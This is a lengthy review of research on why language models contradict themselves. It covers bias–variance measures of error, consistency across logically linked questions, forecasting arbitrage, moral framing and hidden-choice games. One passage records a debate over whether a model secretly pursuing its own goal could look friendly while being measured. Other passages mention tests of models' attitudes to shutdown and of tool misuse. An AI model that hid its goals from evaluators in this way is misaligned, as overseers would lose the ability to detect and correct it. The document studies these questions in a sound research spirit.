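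One version uses the Brier score, which treats each answer as a list of numbers. If the first of three options is correct, the correct list is (1, 0, 0). A model that always picks the second option produces (0, 1, 0). Its error is the sum of the squared differences, 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Its average answer is also (0, 1, 0), so the squared bias is 2 and the variance is 0.

Another model picks the right option half the time and each of the two wrong options a quarter of the time. Its error is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1. Its average answer is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so the squared bias is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. The variance is the remaining 0.625.

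| Model's behaviour | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each option a third of the time | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Right half the time, each wrong option a quarter | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Right 90% of the time, each wrong option 5% | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.185 | 0.925 |

When each answer is a single option, the variance equals the chance that two samples disagree, which is the same formula that Faghih and colleagues apply to wordings. Error-incoherence measures the share of the error that is scatter. The model in the last row has a higher error-incoherence than the one above it, even though its samples disagree less than a third as often, because nearly all of its few errors are scatter.

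Hägele and colleagues mainly reported a version based on logarithms of probabilities, and found similar trends with the Brier score. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), worked on coding tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, and answered questions about their own attitudes to matters such as being switched off.

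They took at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three samples with each, so the variance includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as that of random sampling. For the main GPQA results, the commercial models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one. If a model gives an option 60% in one run and 80% in the next, the difference adds to the variance even though the model favours the same answer both times.

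In the clearest result, Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with length for every model and type of task. In coding, it rose with the number of actions. Averaging several answers reduced it. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. In the third row of the table, averaging five answers would cut the variance to 0.125 and the error from 1 to 0.5. Majority voting reduces scatter in a similar way. An agent can't average several attempts once it has taken an action it can't undo, such as sending the refund.

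The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. They also trained very small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. They also cite an earlier survey in which some people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but this is evidence about people's impressions.

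### Disputes about the result

Models reason longer about hard questions, and their answers to hard questions may also vary more for reasons unrelated to length. To separate the effects of length and difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question. They split each question's samples at the median reasoning length and found much higher error-incoherence in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

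*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them. The difference would then be a property of the question and would tell us nothing about the model.

Another result suggests that length itself doesn't cause error-incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning were the cause, it should have risen. More likely, a model reasons for unusually long when that attempt is going badly. If so, long reasoning is a warning sign that an answer may not be repeatable, but cutting the reasoning short wouldn't help.

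A commenter on a second critique, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, found the result trivial because models naturally make more mistakes on complex tasks. But mistakes don't have to become more scattered as they become more frequent, since a trick question can produce the same wrong answer every time.

RobertM, who wrote that second critique, objects mainly to the ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfect, yet it counts as highly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors replied that this is correct, and that the measure describes only what kind of errors a model makes, not how many. That author would still prefer the almost perfect model, because its rare failures wouldn't amount to pursuing a consistent goal.

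In the coding experiments, a model that passes a single test with probability p has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. The measure therefore tends to rise as a model improves. This objection could explain one of the paper's two main findings, that error-incoherence rose with model size on the hardest questions, where accuracy improved fastest. It can't explain the other, about reasoning length, because models did worse on the questions they reasoned about longest, which should have lowered the measure.

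The fall on easy questions may come from mistakes in the answer key, which the calculation assumes has none. Where the key is wrong, a good model gives the same correct answer every time and is marked wrong. These cases make up a larger share of its remaining errors as it improves.

RobertM also considers the claim about model size basically false, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The paper's author answered that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and defended the weaker claim that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less scattered. The data support this weaker claim, but not a general rise in error-incoherence with size.

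It is less clear that the result applies outside such tests. Bias measures how far an answer is from the correct one, so Hägele and colleagues could calculate it only for questions with a known correct answer. For open-ended questions about safety, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured only the variance. The measure can also mislead when variety is useful. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to play at random, and that a model with no variance would be useless for creative writing.

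Extrapolating to advanced systems is harder still. The paper's author argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. In an exchange with another commenter, RobertM argued that such a model could look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it, with errors that varied but showed no consistent bias. None of the paper's experiments test for this possibility.

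The authors conceded part of the criticism of *The Hot Mess of AI*. One wrote that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The conference abstract still uses "incoherence", while the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". The authors also revised their blog post about the paper after agreeing that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems.

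Hägele and colleagues identify a case in which their forecast would fail. They believe the training objectives in their tasks matched what people wanted. If developers instead train a capable model towards a badly specified goal, it will pursue that goal more and more reliably, and bias will come to dominate its errors.

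## Conflicting answers to logically linked questions

A model can answer a question the same way every time and still contradict itself, because its answers to different questions may conflict. To find such a conflict, someone has to ask both questions and know how their answers constrain each other.

### Five links between questions

| Link | Questions | Conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Is it true that a golden retriever is a dog? Is it false? | Yes, yes |
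| Implication | Is a golden retriever a dog? Is it a mammal? | Yes, no |
| Transitivity | Is a golden retriever a dog? Is every dog a mammal? Is a golden retriever a mammal? | Yes, yes, no |
| Conjunction | Will Ann and Bob both come? Will Ann come? | Yes, no |
| Substitution | What is the best film of 2022? How long is the best film of 2022? How long is (the film just named)? | Two different lengths |

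The dog examples are adapted from *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026). The implication example relies on the reader knowing that dogs are mammals, whereas in the transitivity example the model has affirmed this itself. Researchers also compare a model's answers to mirrored questions ("Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?"), and its answer to a question with its later assessment of that answer.

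A checker has to get the logical link between questions right, or it will report conflicts that don't exist. For example, if Ann and Bob will probably both come, then Ann will probably come. But "Ann will probably come" and "Bob will probably come" don't imply that both will probably come. If each has a 60% chance of coming and they decide independently, the chance that both come is only 36%.

Accuracy on single questions cannot reveal these conflicts. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions and 90% of their negations. Its answers never conflict if it is wrong about the same facts both times, but they conflict on 20% of the facts if the errors don't overlap. Most benchmarks include only one question from each pair, and nobody knows the accuracy of forecasts until the events have happened.

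### Putting a model's answer back into the question

In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) defined two kinds of consistency for questions with several steps. A model has compositional consistency if its final answer stays the same when part of the question is replaced with the model's own answer to that part. For example, a tester asks the model "What is 2 × 3 + 4?" and, separately, the sub-question "2 × 3". The tester then puts the model's sub-answer into the template "What is _ + 4?" and asks the resulting question.

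The model is compositionally consistent if its sub-answer is correct and the last two answers match. It is inconsistent if only one of these conditions holds. If neither holds, the case counts as neither consistent nor inconsistent.

| 2 × 3 | 2 × 3 + 4 | With the model's sub-answer | Verdict | Do the three answers fit together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 | Consistent | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | 6 + 4 = 10 | Inconsistent | No |
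| 5 | 9 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Inconsistent | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Neither | No |

The third row is consistent and the fourth is not, although they look the wrong way round. In the third, the model is wrong about 2 × 3 but uses the same wrong value throughout, so a reader who knew nothing about multiplication would find no conflict. In the fourth, the model has in effect claimed that 2 × 3 is 5, 5 + 4 is 9 and 2 × 3 + 4 is 10, which cannot all be true.

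Chen and colleagues start instead from the principle that questions with the same meaning should get the same answer. "2 × 3 + 4" and "5 + 4" are not equivalent, so a model that answers 9 to both fails by that standard. Chen and colleagues leave the fourth case open because the model's answer to the sub-question may have played no part in its answer to the whole. That may be true of the computation, but the answers are still incompatible. Their definition also needs an answer key for the sub-questions, so it mixes consistency with accuracy. *Operadic consistency* (2026) avoids this by comparing a model's direct answer with the one that follows from its own sub-answers, whether or not those are correct.

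In the original tests, now dated, from 2022 and 2023, the best GPT-3 model and GPT-4 were compositionally consistent less than 50% of the time on nested sums with numbers up to 999, and less than 65% of the time when translating geography questions into database queries. In 90% of the arithmetic inconsistencies, the sub-answer was right but the two totals differed, as in the second row. The models had to give each answer directly, so many of these failures may have been mistakes in long sums.

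Newer models can still answer two sub-questions correctly but the combined question incorrectly. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports this in up to 18% of cases. A single correct sub-answer may be luck, so *Composition Collapse* (2026) first checks that the model gives each fact consistently across paraphrases. A model that passes this check can still fail to work out whether the telephone or powered flight came first. Letting the model reason step by step reduced such failures by a factor of three to five.

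### Predicting one's own answer

Chen and colleagues define a second kind, hypothetical consistency. A model has it if the answer it says it would give to a question matches the answer it actually gives. If it names *Everything Everywhere All At Once* as the best film of 2022, it should also name that film when asked, "What would your response to 'What is the best movie of 2022?' be?"

The definition treats the two questions as equivalent, but the first is about films and the second is about the model. A model that answers the second with *Turning Red* has made a false prediction about itself without contradicting its opinion of the films.

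Chen and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a text and asked it to pick its own continuation from five options. The other four were the real continuation and continuations by three other models, so random guessing would score 20%. The smaller GPT-3 models did no better than that, and the largest scored 26% to 37%. GPT-4 scored 59.9% on everyday dialogue, but only 18% to 27% on Wikipedia articles. Some of the prompts asked only for the next words, which could equally mean the real continuation. In those prompts, only the worked examples showed that the model should pick its own.

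Current models also predict their own behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine evaluations to measure how often models did things such as giving in to pushback or misusing tools, and asked the models to predict these rates. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the models' behaviour slightly better, with a correlation of 0.28. The predictions evidently reflected some general knowledge of AI assistants but little knowledge specific to each model. The most advanced models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

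Earlier studies were more favourable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour outperformed other models trained on the same task. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training can teach narrow predictions, but the gains did not transfer broadly, and the training also changes the behaviour being predicted.

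### Negated and reformulated questions

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of five questions, each with a base question and four versions that have a known logical relation to it. One base question gives the rule that the ground is wet whenever it rains, adds that it is raining now, and asks whether the ground is wet. The correct answer is yes. It should still be yes when one version replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining," and when another asks, "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" For a third version, "Is the ground not wet?", the correct answer is no.

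A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but only 60.3% of its families were consistent. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.9% and 86.6%. Under this definition, a model's consistency cannot be higher than its accuracy, although Gu and Chen present the fact that it was lower for every model as a finding. If a model had 97% accuracy on every question and its errors were independent, only 86% of its families would be consistent (0.97⁵).

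The gap between the two figures is the share of families in which the model got the base question right and at least one of the other versions wrong. In those families, its answers do conflict. The gap is 38.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 12.3 for GPT-5.4 and 1.7 for o4-mini, an older model built for reasoning.

GPT-5.4 did worst on nested negation, where questions wrap a simple statement such as "cats are mammals" in two or three negations. Letting the model reason before answering nearly solved this problem but created another. The table gives the percentage of consistent families.

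| Category (50 families each) | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50 | 94 |
| Conditional fallacies | 84 | 98 |
| Propositional logic ("if", "and", "or") | 86 | 100 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92 | 20 |
| Syllogisms | 94 | 94 |
| De Morgan's laws (negated "and" and "or") | 100 | 100 |
| Several steps of inference | 100 | 100 |

With reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and was wrong every time. In this test, that answer means the premises don't settle the question, so it conflicts with a "yes" to an equivalent question. Giving it to all five versions of a family would be wrong but consistent. The model did this in at most five families, because for one of the five versions it gave that answer in only five families. It therefore gave conflicting answers in at least 35 of the 40 failed families.

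The scores for individual links are harder to interpret. According to the paper, they count families in which the model answered both the base question and its reformulation correctly. By that definition, GPT-5.4's score of 95.4% for double negation with reasoning would mean 16 failures in 350 families, but the model gave 38 wrong answers to double negations in the quantifier families alone. The scores would make sense if they instead counted how often the two answers agree.

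Some conflicts may come from the way English speakers answer negative questions rather than from faulty logic. One person might answer "no" to "Is the ground not wet?" and another "yes, it is", and both mean the same thing. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, point out that a question such as "Is it not probable that ...?" can sound like an invitation to agree. They found that accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between two ways of negating the same question, such as "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it not correct that ...?"

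Hasan and colleagues' main test contains 14,320 questions about words like "probably" and "might". For example, given "Savir is probably going to be at the party", a model must answer whether it is true that he might be there and, in a paired question, whether it is false. A model that always answers yes contradicts itself on every such pair but still gets half the answers right. They therefore calculate accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those where it is no, and use the lower figure. Always answering yes then scores 0%, and random guessing scores 50%. Only 9 of the 29 models, most of them open ones, did better than chance. The others mostly favoured either yes or no regardless of the logic.

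Open questions avoid the ambiguity of "yes" and "no" as answers. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks. "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid would be a reasonable answer. They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one.

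The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with rates of 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. When they changed their answer, they nearly always chose something of the right type, such as another city. Six open models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, although knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid.

The models' internal computations suggest that they did register the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?", though a person might take it for a typing error. In Gemma 3-12B, the negation weakens retrieval of the original answer and boosts a few favoured alternatives of the same type. Yoon and colleagues found the same changes, but weaker, when the model wrongly repeated the original answer. For example, one component's attention to "Spain" and similar words fell from 36% to 9% in successful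 cases and from 38% to 17% in failures. The favoured alternatives can also cause errors. If the model favours Paris for any question about what is not a capital, it will fail when the question is about France.

These failures are contradictions in the ordinary sense, since Madrid cannot both be and not be the capital of Spain. But few users ask such questions, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often a model contradicts itself in normal use.

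### Medical judgements that must follow from other judgements

In some professions, written rules specify how one answer depends on others. Researchers who review clinical trials use a scheme called RoB 2.0 to judge the risk that a trial's design has distorted its result. A reviewer answers 22 questions, such as whether the patients knew which treatment they were getting. A decision map turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each of five domains. The overall rating is normally the worst of the five.

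Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, had ten models make 626 such assessments of 201 trials. Each model answered the detailed questions and gave domain and overall ratings. The researchers then applied the rules to the model's detailed answers and compared the results with the ratings it had given. This is a purer test of consistency than the reformulated questions, because a model can pass with wrong answers as long as its ratings follow from them.

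Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best results:

| Level | What the model has to do | Single judgements that pass | Assessments with no failure at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed questions | Mark a question "not applicable" exactly when earlier answers make it so | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Domains | Give the rating that its detailed answers imply | 87.6% | 46.8% |
| Overall rating | Give the worst of the domain ratings | 99.6% | 99.6% |

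Only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent at every level. Gemini 3 Flash reached 38.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 29.9% and GPT 5.1 23.8%. Four of the six open models were below 2%.

Huang, Tang and colleagues describe an "error compounding effect", in which small mistakes in the detailed answers grow as the model combines them. Their results suggest a simpler explanation, that mismatches occur independently in each domain. Gemini's ratings matched its detailed answers in 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of cases in the five domains. If the mismatches were independent, all five ratings would match 47% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. The inconsistency arises when Gemini rates the domains, especially the second, which concerns departures from the planned treatment. The final step hardly ever fails, since taking the worst of five ratings is easy.

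A mismatch doesn't show which answer is wrong. RoB 2.0 treats the domain rating from the decision map as a proposal, so a reviewer may have good reason to depart from it. But Huang, Tang and colleagues report that accuracy improved by 2% to 24%, depending on the model, when they used the rules to derive ratings from the model's detailed answers instead of using its direct ratings. They ran each model only once, so some of the mismatches may not recur.

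### Probabilities and guaranteed losses

Bets are a natural way to measure how large a conflict between probabilities is. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.6 should accept 0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1.00 if the event happens. If the forecaster also gives 0.6 to the event not happening, tickets on both outcomes cost 1.20 together. Exactly one of them will pay, so a forecaster who buys both loses 0.20 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees such a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone can make a Dutch book against a forecaster if and only if the forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent.

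Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a version of this idea in which a trader corrects the forecaster's probabilities. Moving a probability from p to q earns the trader log q − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For an event with probability a and its negation with probability b, it is

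−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If both probabilities are 0.6, the trader's best move is to change both to 0.5. Whether or not the event happens, the trader loses log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on one and gains log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the other, for a profit of about 0.04. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give roughly that minimum.

The logarithms make the measure stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is as far from 1 as the 1.1 total of 0.5 and 0.6, but they score 0.057. The stricter score is sensible because an answer of 1% differs by a factor of eleven from the 11% that the other answer implies.

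The study applies the measure to ten rules. One is that the probability of two events both happening can't exceed the probability of either. Another is that this joint probability must equal the probability of the first event times the probability of the second given the first. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the negation rule in 58% of cases and the paraphrase rule, which requires the same probability for two wordings of one question, in 56%. On questions made from news articles, the figures were 52% and 53%. Most of the negation failures may therefore have had nothing to do with negation, since a model whose estimates shift this much between two wordings will break almost any rule that requires equality. Rules that only set a limit are easier to satisfy. The model broke the rule that an event can't be more probable than its consequence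 in 27% of cases on the market questions and 18% on the news questions.

More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusts its probabilities to make them consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others. A forecaster can satisfy several of the rules by answering 50% to every question.

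Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the forecaster's reasoning. The forecaster, GPT-5.1, could violate logic by, for example, giving a candidate a higher chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. They trained a smaller model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them together. The smaller model reduced violations by 82% to 90% and the forecasts' average squared error by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%. A model without this training removed every violation but made the forecasts 4% less accurate.

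### Current models as bookmakers

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges, using a separate session for each question. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B gave 40.0% to a small loss and 38.3% to a small gain, which add up to 78.3%, but gave 81.7% to one or the other.

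The researchers calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a trader could guarantee from all 14 answers. This profit also equals the smallest amount by which every probability must be free to move for the answers to become consistent. The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, so the first model's probabilities needed to move by at most about 0.2 percentage points on average, and the second's by at most about 20. The models differed far less in accuracy.

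Random sampling explains little of the inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. The model was less consistent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the user added irrelevant remarks such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Some remarks increased the inconsistency tenfold, and an uninformed guess that the probability was around 70% had the largest effect.

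Asking about all 14 events in one query nearly eliminated it. The model could evidently make its probabilities consistent when it was given all the questions together, but not when it answered each without seeing the others. This may also explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested prediction markets correctly when shown the related markets together. However, users usually ask one question at a time.

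Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly consistent by this measure. They also note that their measure describes a model's responses, which may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense.

### When moral answers seem to conflict

All these tests depend on a fixed relation between the questions. In ethics, that relation is often disputed. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models about four moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, they wrote three prompts reflecting each of three schools: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences; and virtue ethics, which considers the character of the person acting. They compared answers only within a school, because different schools are expected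 to disagree. They translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions.

The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%, but that figure comes from one dilemma under one school, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all the dilemmas and schools, the results add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or 18%.

In the dilemma with the 78% rate, a dying woman with dementia asks every morning where her husband is. He died five years ago, but her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One deontological prompt describes this lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth. Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both include the question "Is this morally correct?", but "this" is the lie in the first prompt and the truth in the second. A model could answer yes to both without contradiction if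 it treats either choice as acceptable.

Llama 3.1 didn't give a clear yes or no to either question. It wrote that the first answer depends on "the motivations and consequences", and that the second depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. Neither answer rules out the other, but Nokhiz and colleagues count them as conflicting because the two conditions are not the same. A decision can depend on both conditions, and weighing harm is one way of considering consequences.

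A dilemma about library funding has a different problem, which is that its two utilitarian prompts describe different consequences. In one, giving money to small rural branches would greatly increase overall benefit. In the other, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A utilitarian who accepted each prompt's premise should answer the two differently, but both of Llama's answers leaned towards equal access. The conflict appeared in the translation, which turned "morally correct" in one answer into an obligation and "could be considered morally justifiable" in the other into permission to do the opposite.

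The study therefore shows that framing changes how these models discuss a dilemma, but not that they hold conflicting moral views. To test for conflicting views, a researcher would have to ask about the same act with the same facts and change only the framing. The question should also require a definite verdict, such as whether the lie is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, because two answers of "it depends" can usually both be right from one moral standpoint, while "permissible" and "forbidden" cannot. The researcher would also have to run each prompt many times, because a model that gives both verdicts in response to the same wording is unstable regardless of the framing.

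If the verdicts still differed reliably, the researcher could show the model both and ask what justifies the difference. The model might withdraw one of them, which would confirm the conflict. Or it might give a relevant consideration, such as that the mother will forget the truth and have to grieve again the next day. The model could have invented that explanation on the spot, but the researcher can test it. If the consideration really affects the model's verdicts, then in new cases the verdict should change when the person can remember the truth, and stay the same when only the framing changes.

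## Why models contradict themselves

Random sampling explains why a model can give two answers to the same question, and outcome rewards help explain why its answer can differ from what its reasoning supports. Researchers have proposed four other causes of incoherence. A model may have no settled answer before it writes one, it may build on its own mistakes, it may make poor use of text that came much earlier, and the wording of a question may change which facts it recalls. The evidence for these four causes is uneven, and none accounts for every kind of contradiction.

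### No settled answer before writing

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, conclude that a chatbot asked to think of an object in a game of twenty questions never picks one. It writes each reply to fit the earlier ones, and at the end it names something that all the replies allow. They imagine a person who asks the chatbot yes-or-no questions, gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot says it was, for example, a teapot. When the person has it regenerate this last response, it names a bucket, which fits its earlier replies equally well. A player who had picked an object at the start would name the same one both times. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares the chatbot's way of playing to a version of the game described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the object emerges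 only from the questions.

This was a thought experiment, but later tests support it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which one they had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. With fixed parameters, a model's internal state depends only on the text so far, and that text was identical in every run, so runs that ended in different answers can't have contained different choices beforehand. The models can keep a choice if it is somewhere in the text. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

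Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used only yes-or-no questions to test whether a model had made a hidden choice. They told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. For a player who picks one number and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of a "yes" must add up to 1. Seven of the 17 models tested never said yes. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, which is close to 1, but its total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty.

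A model that hasn't made a choice doesn't necessarily contradict itself. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) paused a guessing game after every turn and, in a copy of the conversation, asked the model which target it had selected. The named target changed at least once in 94% to 100% of the dialogues. They describe this as drift in the model's internal beliefs. Shkolnikov objects that the question adds text, so the answer shows only what the model favours after reading it. Either way, GPT-4o's named target changed in every dialogue, yet a language model used as a judge found no contradictions among its yes-or-no replies.

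Training results suggest that changing targets and contradictions are partly separate problems. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to keep its stated target stable. This reduced the share of turns in which the target changed from 37% to 14%, but every dialogue still contained a contradiction. A different training objective reduced the share of dialogues with a contradiction to 14%, but the target still changed in 32% of turns.

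In a longer game by Huang, Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o answered questions such as whether its object was heavier than an elephant. After about 75 questions on average, its answers had ruled out all 60 possible objects. It reached the limit of 250 questions without a contradiction in only 13.5% of games. The researchers attribute this to the model not keeping a hidden choice of object from one question to the next. But when they told GPT-4o the object at every question and gave it the correct rankings by properties such as weight and size, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Each question then only required comparing two items on a list, so most of the failures must have another cause.

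Chat services make the problem worse by discarding a model's hidden reasoning after each turn. If the model picks a word for Hangman while reasoning, it can no longer see that word when the player makes the next guess. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) document such failures in the commercial versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They also tested four open models, copying each game after four turns. In one copy they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using five words that fitted the letters so far. The models kept to a single secret in 2% to 12% of games when they couldn't see their earlier reasoning, and in 82% to 98% when they could. A short private note, rewritten every turn, worked almost as well (76% to 100%). Shanahan and colleagues had suggested this remedy in a footnote.

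Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a host who sees only the public conversation can't play properly. Suppose the letters so far fit both "cat" and "hat", and the player guesses C. The host has to reveal the letter if the word is "cat" and reject it if the word is "hat". If the reply depends only on the visible text, the host gives each reply with the same probability in both cases, so it must sometimes be wrong for at least one of the words.

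The proof shows that such a host can't play correctly for every possible word, but it doesn't rule out a host whose secret word is always "cat". Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model as a similar host, which gives hints about one particular word that appears in neither its prompt nor its training data. The word is stored in the model's parameters, so the model doesn't need a note of it.

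When a question itself points to an answer, models also often favour one before they write anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a way to look for this. Researchers average the model's internal activity just before it starts reasoning, once over questions it goes on to answer "yes" and once over those it answers "no". They then check whether the activity for a new question leans towards "yes" or "no". *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, sometimes before its first word of reasoning. Pushing the internal activity towards the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

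*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode answers before they write out their reasoning. But *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a readable answer doesn't always mean the model has decided, because a probe placed just before the model mentions a candidate answer may be detecting only the coming mention. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting a model as committed once it favours its final answer by a sufficient margin and doesn't switch to another before stating it.

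The lack of a settled answer best explains disagreement between responses when neither the prompt nor the training data has fixed an answer. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for a date three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. But the lack of a settled answer cannot explain why a model contradicts a sentence it has already written, because the answer is then already in the text.

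### Building on an earlier mistake

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) argue in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that models make false claims to support an answer they have already given. In their example, GPT-4 answered no when asked whether 9677 is prime, and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

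Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. More than 95% of the responses began with "yes" or "no". The questions about primes and flights take several steps to answer, and the researchers argue that a model can't do them all while producing a single token. In their account, the model guesses, then writes an explanation to fit the guess already in the text. When asked about their false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Every claim in these checks was false, so a model biased towards answering "no" would also have done well.

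Snowballing makes a response more consistent. "Not prime" and "13 × 745 = 9677" support each other, and the conflict appears only when someone asks in another conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677. A model that wrote "not prime" and then correctly found no factors would contradict itself within one text, which would at least warn the reader.

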